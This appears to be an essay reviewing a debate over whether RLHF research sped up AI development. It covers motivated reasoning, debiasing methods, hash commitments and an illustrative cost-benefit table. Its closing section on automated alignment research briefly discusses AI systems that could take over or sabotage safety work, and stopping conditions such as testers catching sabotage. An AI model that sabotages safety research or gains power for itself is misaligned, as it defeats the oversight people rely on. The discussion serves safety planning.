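A commenter whom Ngo calls Lukas suggested two ways Ngo could prove the charge. Ngo could show that no honest weighing of costs and benefits would favour the work. He could also show that the arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that rationalisation explained them better than a real attempt to find the truth. Lukas was not convinced that this was true of Christiano's essay.

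Ngo agreed that these were the options. He did not think he could show that the costs clearly outweighed the benefits, because the people he criticises appeal to counterfactuals that are hard to check. He pointed instead to flaws in their reasoning, such as Christiano's failure to discuss ChatGPT.

Ngo also objected that Christiano had not discussed the InstructGPT results. When a commenter asked about Barnes's doubt that those results would hold up with other judges, Ngo conceded that this could greatly reduce the effect he had quoted, but he maintained that the omission was suspicious whether or not the results held up. His objection is partly fair, because Christiano had written that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF and so should have discussed a published comparison between them. But if the charge of bias does not depend on how much RLHF mattered, nobody can rebut it by showing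 that RLHF mattered little.

Marks, who thinks most of Christiano's reasons are sound, gives a scientific argument for building RLHF first. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone had produced the result, because they would have had no simpler method for comparison.

Marks expects nearly all progress in alignment to help companies sell products, so he wants assessors to compare the speedup with the benefits. He objected that Ngo seemed to assume the benefits were close to zero. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably make the comparison. But if nobody can estimate the benefits, Ngo has no grounds to assume they were small, though he can still argue that Christiano was too confident.

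Marks suggests checking a researcher's motives by asking whether they would be happy for every AI company to have their results. Christiano published his work on RLHF, so giving OpenAI an advantage was probably not his main aim. Marks admits that he and Christiano could still be rationalising in other ways.

Ordinary disagreement might explain much of what Ngo attributes to bias. One commenter pointed out that someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work, say 90%, will see less harm in making those systems capable sooner. Someone who cares more about how good the future is than about the chance of surviving to see it may also accept more acceleration. People can hold either view, even if it is wrong, without having worked on RLHF or wanting to excuse it.

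### Yudkowsky's reaction

A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had very much liked "the RLHF paper". This surprised Ngo and moved him "a bit" from thinking that the work had predictably gone badly towards thinking that it had been a reasonable bet.

Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the 2020 paper on summaries, not the original work on RLHF. Yudkowsky called the foresight of the paper's authors unprecedented at the time. It is unclear whether Ngo had seen this correction when he replied.

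Yudkowsky's praise is good evidence that a severe critic could see scientific value in the work before ChatGPT. It doesn't show that he approved of RLHF as a strategy, or that Christiano judged the results fairly in 2023. Someone can make a reasonable bet that turns out badly and then misjudge the damage. Ngo noted that his own idea of good science differs from Yudkowsky's, and continued to accuse the field of rationalising.

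### The same test for the critics

Habryka's case begins with the most dramatic event. He argued that the effects of new products are so uneven that someone who picks the biggest one may well underestimate it. But picking the event that looks biggest can also lead to an overestimate. Suppose ten events each added 10 units of investment, and an observer's estimate of each is off by up to 5 units in either direction, with all errors equally likely. On average, the event that looks biggest will appear to have added about 14 units, although it added only 10.

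He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after UBS published user figures for ChatGPT. He had expected fast growth, but not the fastest of any consumer product in history. The revision was reasonable, since popularity affects investment, and he explained it openly.

Whether Habryka raised his estimate by the right amount depends on how much he would have lowered it after disappointing news. A 50% increase takes his original figure of $10 billion to $15 billion. If he had given the sales growth a 40% chance, his estimate without it should have been about $6.7 billion, because 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 6.7 is about 10. He said only that he had given this outcome "some decent probability". A critic who raises an estimate after good sales but would not have lowered it after poor ones is making the same mistake that critics see in researchers.

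The user figures also do not show how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. They may even weaken Habryka's argument about replaceability, because so much unmet demand would have given other companies a strong reason to release a chatbot. The same figures could therefore raise estimates of ChatGPT's total effect while lowering estimates of the researchers' counterfactual impact.

In that exchange Habryka focused on commercial effects and did not estimate RLHF's effect on safety. His later rule that the safety movement's benefits should be counted as broadly as its harms applies to RLHF too.

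Ngo's history contains several errors or overstatements, and those relevant to this dispute all favour his thesis. He seems to have misread the InstructGPT comparison, he stated a guess about Sydney's training as fact, and he withdrew his claim that Amodei would not hold back the scaling laws paper. He also gave Christiano only limited credit for leaving OpenAI to work in government, because he thought this meant exchanging one kind of power for another. A commenter pointed out that Christiano had first left to do theory at a small organisation.

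Motivated reasoning would produce errors that all point the same way, but so would chance in a sample this small. Readers who disagreed with Ngo would also have looked hardest for mistakes that helped his case. He responded well to several corrections, but he has an incentive to be severe because the history has won him respect. He writes that he deliberately gives less weight to people's stated motives than the community usually does. That may help him notice self-deception, but it leaves an honest researcher with few ways to persuade him.

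Another insider, the commenter who had pressed EleutherAI to keep quiet about chain-of-thought prompting, also worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, studying how models exploit imperfect measures of success. They agreed with much of the general criticism in Ngo's history but said it did not describe their own reasoning, and their main conclusion was that they had been right. They now doubt that their research helped alignment, but remain confident that it did not help capabilities. This confidence may be too high, because companies that train models with RLHF also need to know when a reward model stops being reliable.

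### Telling bias from a correct judgment

Researchers should sometimes conclude that their work helped, because some work does help. Suppose an honest assessor calls a project helpful 80% of the time when it helped and 20% of the time when it did harm, while a biased assessor's rates are 95% and 70%. For a reader who starts at even odds, a favourable verdict should raise the estimated chance that the project helped to 80% if the assessor is honest, but only to 58% if the assessor is biased. Proving bias therefore makes a favourable verdict much weaker evidence that the project helped, but does not make it evidence of harm.

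With the same numbers, a favourable verdict alone is weak evidence that the assessor is biased. Suppose a reader initially thinks an assessor is equally likely to be honest or biased. A favourable verdict raises the chance of bias to only 54% if the project clearly helped, but to 78% if it clearly did harm. To infer much bias from Christiano's conclusion, a critic must already know that RLHF did harm, which is what the critic and Christiano disagree about.

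Predictions written down before the outcome are better evidence, because nobody can adjust them to fit what happened. If Christiano recorded in 2018 what results he expected from debate, and by when, readers could compare those expectations with the outcome and see whether he lowered his opinion of the benefits when the results were late. His 2023 account of the schedule is useful, but he wrote it after he knew the outcome.

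*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, predicted that it would be "a big deal" and recommended it even to people interested only in capabilities. An outsider could therefore see the commercial promise of RLHF before ChatGPT, so Habryka's emphasis on it need not be hindsight. But InstructGPT appeared after Christiano had left OpenAI, so the post is weaker evidence of what he should have expected between 2017 and 2020. The post also suggested separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the human preference data, which would have helped settle the later argument about ChatGPT.

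Old comments could also help test the charge that defenders of RLHF changed their arguments. Habryka noted that some of the discussions he remembered had taken place online and might be worth rereading, but neither he nor Christiano quoted them. Christiano's later defence was consistent if he wrote before ChatGPT that companies would adopt RLHF once it became profitable, but if he wrote that they probably wouldn't adopt it without safety researchers, he changed his argument in a direction that suited him. The comments could also show whether Habryka predicted a commercial boom beforehand or only remembers doing so.

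## How can researchers judge their past work more fairly?

Most researchers who look back on a project have no written predictions to check, so they rely on memory. Psychologists have tested a few ways to make such judgments more accurate. Participants in the debate under *What just happened?* proposed several more, but offered no experiments to support them. The proposals address different errors, so no single one is enough.

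### Listing what other people did

People overclaim credit mainly because they remember their own work better than other people's. One remedy is to have them think about each collaborator before they judge their own contribution. Savitsky, Van Boven and colleagues (2005) tested this with debate teams, MBA groups and academic projects in *The unpacking effect in allocations of responsibility for group tasks*. People who considered their collaborators one by one claimed a significantly smaller share of the work.

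It seems to work because people otherwise think of the rest of the group as one unit, and a category seems bigger once someone names its parts. Caruso and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people thought they were more likely to die from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

Caruso and colleagues tested the remedy on the journal authors described earlier. Some authors stated only their own share of the work. Others first wrote down their co-authors' initials, thought about what each person had done, and gave everyone a percentage. Considering co-authors in this way lowered the average share that authors claimed for themselves by about 4.5 percentage points, after adjusting for author order and group size.

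Considering collaborators first can also make people claim too little credit. In another of their experiments, groups of four wrote an essay together, and everyone could easily see who was writing. People who judged only their own share claimed 25.6% on average, close to the correct average of 25%. Those who considered the others first claimed 21%, so a group's claims added up to only about 84%.

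The bigger danger for a safety researcher is listing who else contributed to the AI boom but not who else contributed to the safety gain, which would make the judgment more biased.

Researchers can break up effects in the same way as groups. "Acceleration" covers many small effects, and an assessor who lists them separately is less likely to count them as zero. But the grouping may affect the answer. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that how people allocated money depended on how the options were grouped, though less so when people had relevant experience. An assessor who gives acceleration six rows and safety one might therefore give acceleration too much weight.

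Asking for a long list can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues asked some students to list three of their contributions to a group project and others to list ten. Those asked for ten found it harder and claimed a smaller share of the work. An assessor who struggles to think of ten harms might likewise conclude that a project did little harm, when its harms are just hard to see.

Thinking about others also has side effects. Among people in the essay groups who had considered the others, those who had done most of the writing enjoyed the task less (3.65 out of 7) than those who had done little (5.12). In *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006), people divided a scarce resource. Those who thought about the other members said it was fair to take less for themselves, but then took more.

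*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), by the same researchers, suggests a reason. Thinking about other people can make someone expect them to be selfish, particularly in a competition. AI companies are competing, so researchers who imagine what a rival would have done may too readily believe that the rival would have done the same work. These experiments did not test that, but the possibility is a reason to look for evidence of what rivals were planning.

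### Considering the opposite

Motivated reasoning needs a different remedy, because someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion can remember everyone's work and still look only for facts that support it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them material that made it more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

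A researcher could suppose that an independent panel has found their project harmful, then write down the most likely reasons. A critic could do the same, supposing that the panel has found it helpful.

The exercise may also help with numbers. People's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, found that experts were less affected by such a figure after they had listed arguments against it. Habryka's $10 billion was the starting point for much of his argument with Christiano, so it would have been a good figure to list arguments against.

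None of these studies asked people to judge years of their own work. A motivated researcher can also write a weak case for the other side, and even a sincere attempt can miss the main point. Marks tried to restate Ngo's view, writing that safety researchers lend credibility to a label that AI companies use for recruiting. Ngo replied that this was part of his view, but his main point was that researchers rely on a kind of reasoning that incentives easily corrupt. Researchers are therefore safer asking someone who holds the opposite view to write the case for it.

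### Stating beliefs in advance

Ngo wants people who make complicated decisions to state their cruxes, meaning the beliefs the decision depends on. They should say publicly if one of these beliefs turns out to be false or if their reasons change. This would make it harder to replace a failed argument with a new one unnoticed. He wants individuals to do this because often nobody is responsible for a group's statement.

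Ngo gives Dario Amodei as an example. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, the company's employees and the rest of the field could have responded better when it began advancing them.

Ngo also suggests his own crux, that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. This is hard to use because readers could keep disagreeing about whether a project was deep or its authors had integrity. A better crux would specify a result and a date. For Christiano's early work, it could have been that debate would produce interesting results with small language models by 2020.

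People can still choose cruxes that are unlikely to fail, and even a good crux achieves little if nobody checks it later. Ngo says almost none of the field's most influential figures have published a retrospective on their work, apart from Christiano and, to some extent, Irving. He names several who haven't, including Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder Open Philanthropy.

Ngo also suggested a rough way to tell how much a project's value depends on later work. Some research aims directly at the hard parts of alignment, some is meant to make that research possible, and some only supports the second kind. He put Christiano's early theory in the first group, Christiano's RLHF research in the second, and Amodei's work on larger models in the third.

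If, for illustration, each step had a 50% chance of leading to the next, building larger models would lead to research on the hard problems only a quarter of the time, while any acceleration could begin immediately. A team doing supporting work should therefore say what research it expects to make possible and later check whether anyone did it.

### Treating counterfactuals as rationalisation

Ngo proposes a stricter rule, under which the community would assume that people are rationalising when they rely on a claim about what would have happened otherwise that is very hard to evaluate. He would exempt people who have shown a lot of integrity, for example enough that others can be confident they would report their own employer's misconduct.

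He compares such arguments to an investor who says the stock market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. The investor might be right, but success depends on predicting what many other people will do.

Lukas, the commenter who had asked how Ngo could prove the charge of rationalisation, objected to this rule. He agreed that counterfactuals are hard and that people often rationalise, but saw no great alternative. He would rather people do their best, with some self-deception, than follow a rule so strict that it demands conformity and excludes many strategies that might do good. Ngo replied that alignment researchers should find an alternative or "go sit on a beach somewhere". Lukas thinks the field's work does more good than harm by a good margin, so in his view it would be a loss if they quit.

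Neither of them pointed out that the rule, applied consistently, would discredit the critics' main charge as well as Christiano's defence. The charge that RLHF research hastened the AI boom is also a counterfactual that is hard to check. The exception for people with integrity would not solve this, because it would replace an argument about the work with one about people's character.

Another commenter thought that worries about rationalisation instead favour standard methods such as textbook economics, because people can more easily check each other's work. That reasoning would support a milder rule, under which people could appeal to any counterfactual but would have to say who would have done the work, when, and what else would have changed. Ngo complains that defenders often hint at a counterfactual without specifying it, and this rule would expose that without excluding honest attempts.

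### The publication test

Marks's test of motives, described earlier, is whether researchers would be happy for every AI company to have their results. It detects favouritism towards one company but is a poor guide to whether the work accelerates AI in general. An inventor who is proud of a method can easily be happy for every company to have it, even if it makes them all faster. Christiano published his RLHF research, so anyone could use it, including companies that cared little about safety. A researcher worried about acceleration should also ask whether it would be good for the least careful company to have the result a year sooner.

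A failed test can also be misleading, because some of Marks's unpublished work is just routine. He still accepts that publishing less may be a bad sign about his choice of projects.

The test relies on how researchers say they would feel, but what they publish is better evidence. Marks likes the idea of requiring AI companies to devote substantial computing power to open research. This would make favouritism harder, but it could also spread methods that speed up AI.

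### Credit for restraint and charges for harm

Researchers who hold back an idea usually cannot prove that they had it. One commenter suggested that they post a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. Anyone who later sees the text can check that it produces the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash. Once others had found the idea, the researcher would reveal the text, which would prove that it existed when the hash was posted. Researchers should add some random characters to the text before computing the hash, because otherwise people could guess a short idea and check their guess against the hash.

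Someone else had considered doing this but decided it was not worth the effort, because to prove they had a good version of an idea, they would have had to write a lot and perhaps run experiments. The earlier objection that having an idea is only a small part of the work applies here too, though one commenter thought this was true only because most ideas are bad, and not true of the right ones.

A researcher could also post 100 hashes and reveal only the two ideas that worked, so readers would need to know how many hashes the researcher had posted and eventually see all the texts. Posting a hash also doesn't prove that the researcher held back, since a company could post one and use the idea in secret. The credit should depend on how long the silence delayed others. If Kulveit's group had posted hashes of its ideas about scratchpads in early 2023, it could have proved that it had them, but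 Google researchers had already published a closely related technique.

Another proposal in the thread was to give negative credit for harm, much as a government taxes pollution. Researchers would then not need to prove that something did not happen. If the penalty were accurate, the harmful project in the earlier example would score −2 instead of +6, and the researcher who dropped it would rank higher.

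An accurate charge requires someone to estimate the diffuse harm, which is the original problem. Without good estimates, the charge would fall mostly on people whose harm is easy to trace, and might encourage others to hide what they did. It would also be unfair to projects with diffuse benefits unless assessors tried equally hard to credit those benefits.

### A worked assessment of RLHF research

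The following example uses invented numbers to apply one rule to every effect of RLHF research. For each effect, the assessor estimates how much it matters per year and how many years sooner it came because of the safety researchers, then multiplies the two. This is the replaceability formula given earlier for effects that build up evenly over time.

Effects that depend on the same event must have the same delay. If ChatGPT would otherwise have come six months later, the commercial race would have started six months later, and the public would also have waited six more months for a chatbot that follows instructions.

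| Effect | Easy to trace? | Points per year (range) | Came sooner by (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models follow instructions better | Yes | +2 (+1 to +3) | 6 months (3–12) |
| The public pays more attention to AI risks | No | +2 (0 to +4) | 6 months (3–12) |
| Rivals rush to release chatbots | Yes | −4 (−6 to −2) | 6 months (3–12) |
| Investment, recruits and copied methods speed up AI | No | −6 (−10 to −2) | 6 months (3–12) |
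| Researchers learn how RLHF works and fails | Yes | +2 (+1 to +3) | 2 years (0.5–3) |
| Researchers gain skills and build better methods | No | +1 (0 to +2) | 2 years (0.5–3) |
| Fewer people work on problems companies ignore | No | −1 (−2 to 0) | 2 years (0.5–3) |

The first four effects add up to −6 points a year, or −3 points over six months. The last three add up to +2 points a year, or +4 over two years. The total is +1, a small net benefit. An assessor who counted only the effects that are easy to trace would get +3.

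The ranges are more informative than the total. Taking the least favourable end of every range gives a total of −18, and taking the most favourable gives +18. Both extremes are unlikely, but an assessor with these ranges could not confidently say whether the research helped.

The assumption most likely to reverse the verdict is that safety research on RLHF would have started two years later without Christiano and his colleagues. The total becomes negative if the delay is less than 18 months, and it is −2 if the delay is six months. An assessor should therefore find out what other researchers were planning at the time and what they could have done without OpenAI's work.

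People who accept the overhang argument would change the table differently. If faster progress later would have cancelled half the harm from the race and the investment, the total would be +3.5. It would stay positive as long as safety research would otherwise have started more than three months later.

The same table shows how applying replaceability to only one side changes the total, even when the estimates of how much each effect matters per year stay the same. If a defender counts five years of every benefit in full, as if nobody else would have produced it, but reduces the harms as before, the total becomes +28. A critic who counts five years of every harm in full but reduces the benefits gets −47.

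### Automated alignment research

Researchers can judge a project more fairly if it has only just begun, because they can still record what people expect of it. One example is the effort to get AI systems to do alignment research, which Ngo thinks Anthropic has pushed hard towards over the last year.

Marks supports a broader plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. For this to work, a generation must not take over or sabotage the safety work, and must be good enough at it to be useful. He argues that if the plan has any chance, people should care a lot about small improvements in each of these respects.

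Ngo objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He can easily imagine that people trying this a few years ago would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The commenter who had worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team said that improving models' conceptual research so that they can help with alignment is "a very tenuous story of impact." Someone else saw a benefit in automation, because it lets researchers without money or institutional support try unusual ideas.

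The replaceability rule helps here. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that can do AI research. If the companies would have built these systems almost as soon without a safety team's help, the team does little harm by helping, but alignment researchers would also have had almost the same assistants almost as soon. The team's main contribution would be any work that makes the assistants better at alignment in particular.

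Such a contribution may be possible, because alignment often involves tasks that are hard to score, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Marks thinks AI currently speeds up this kind of work much less than work with a clear score. But Ngo suspects that grading such tasks may be the next big bottleneck for capabilities, so the verdict could reverse if methods developed for alignment help capabilities research just as much.

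Researchers can test whether a project's gains were specific to alignment by measuring a model's performance on alignment tasks and general ability tasks before and after training. A *Safetywashing* co-author recommended that safety researchers report how closely their benchmarks track general ability instead of arguing about it. Another commenter noted that such measurements are fairly cheap. They would not show how much a project sped up the whole industry.

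A team working on automated alignment research could write down the following now:

- The safety results it expects, with dates and probabilities. For example, it might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 its AI systems will find a serious flaw in a safety method and outside researchers will confirm it.
- How soon other companies would build similar systems without the team's help, and how soon anyone would use them for alignment.
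- The models' scores on alignment and capabilities tasks before and after each round of training.
- How much computing power the systems spend on each kind of research, and which capabilities teams use them.
- Which other projects the team considered, and why it rejected them.
- What result would make the team stop, and who outside the company would decide whether it had happened.

The stopping condition needs particular care. Ngo criticised Marks's requirement that an AI system not take over, because people have no reliable signal of how close a takeover is and can believe the plan is working until it fails. He would rather ask whether the system gains more power for itself than people gain by using it, though he admits that control is hard to define. A more practical condition might be that outside testers catch a model sabotaging safety research, since this could happen well before a disaster.

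Some of this information would help competitors, so a company may not want to publish it. The company could instead give the document to an outside evaluator and post a hash of it, then release the text once it is no longer sensitive. Hashes work better for forecasts than for withheld ideas, because a forecast only has to show what the team expected at the time.
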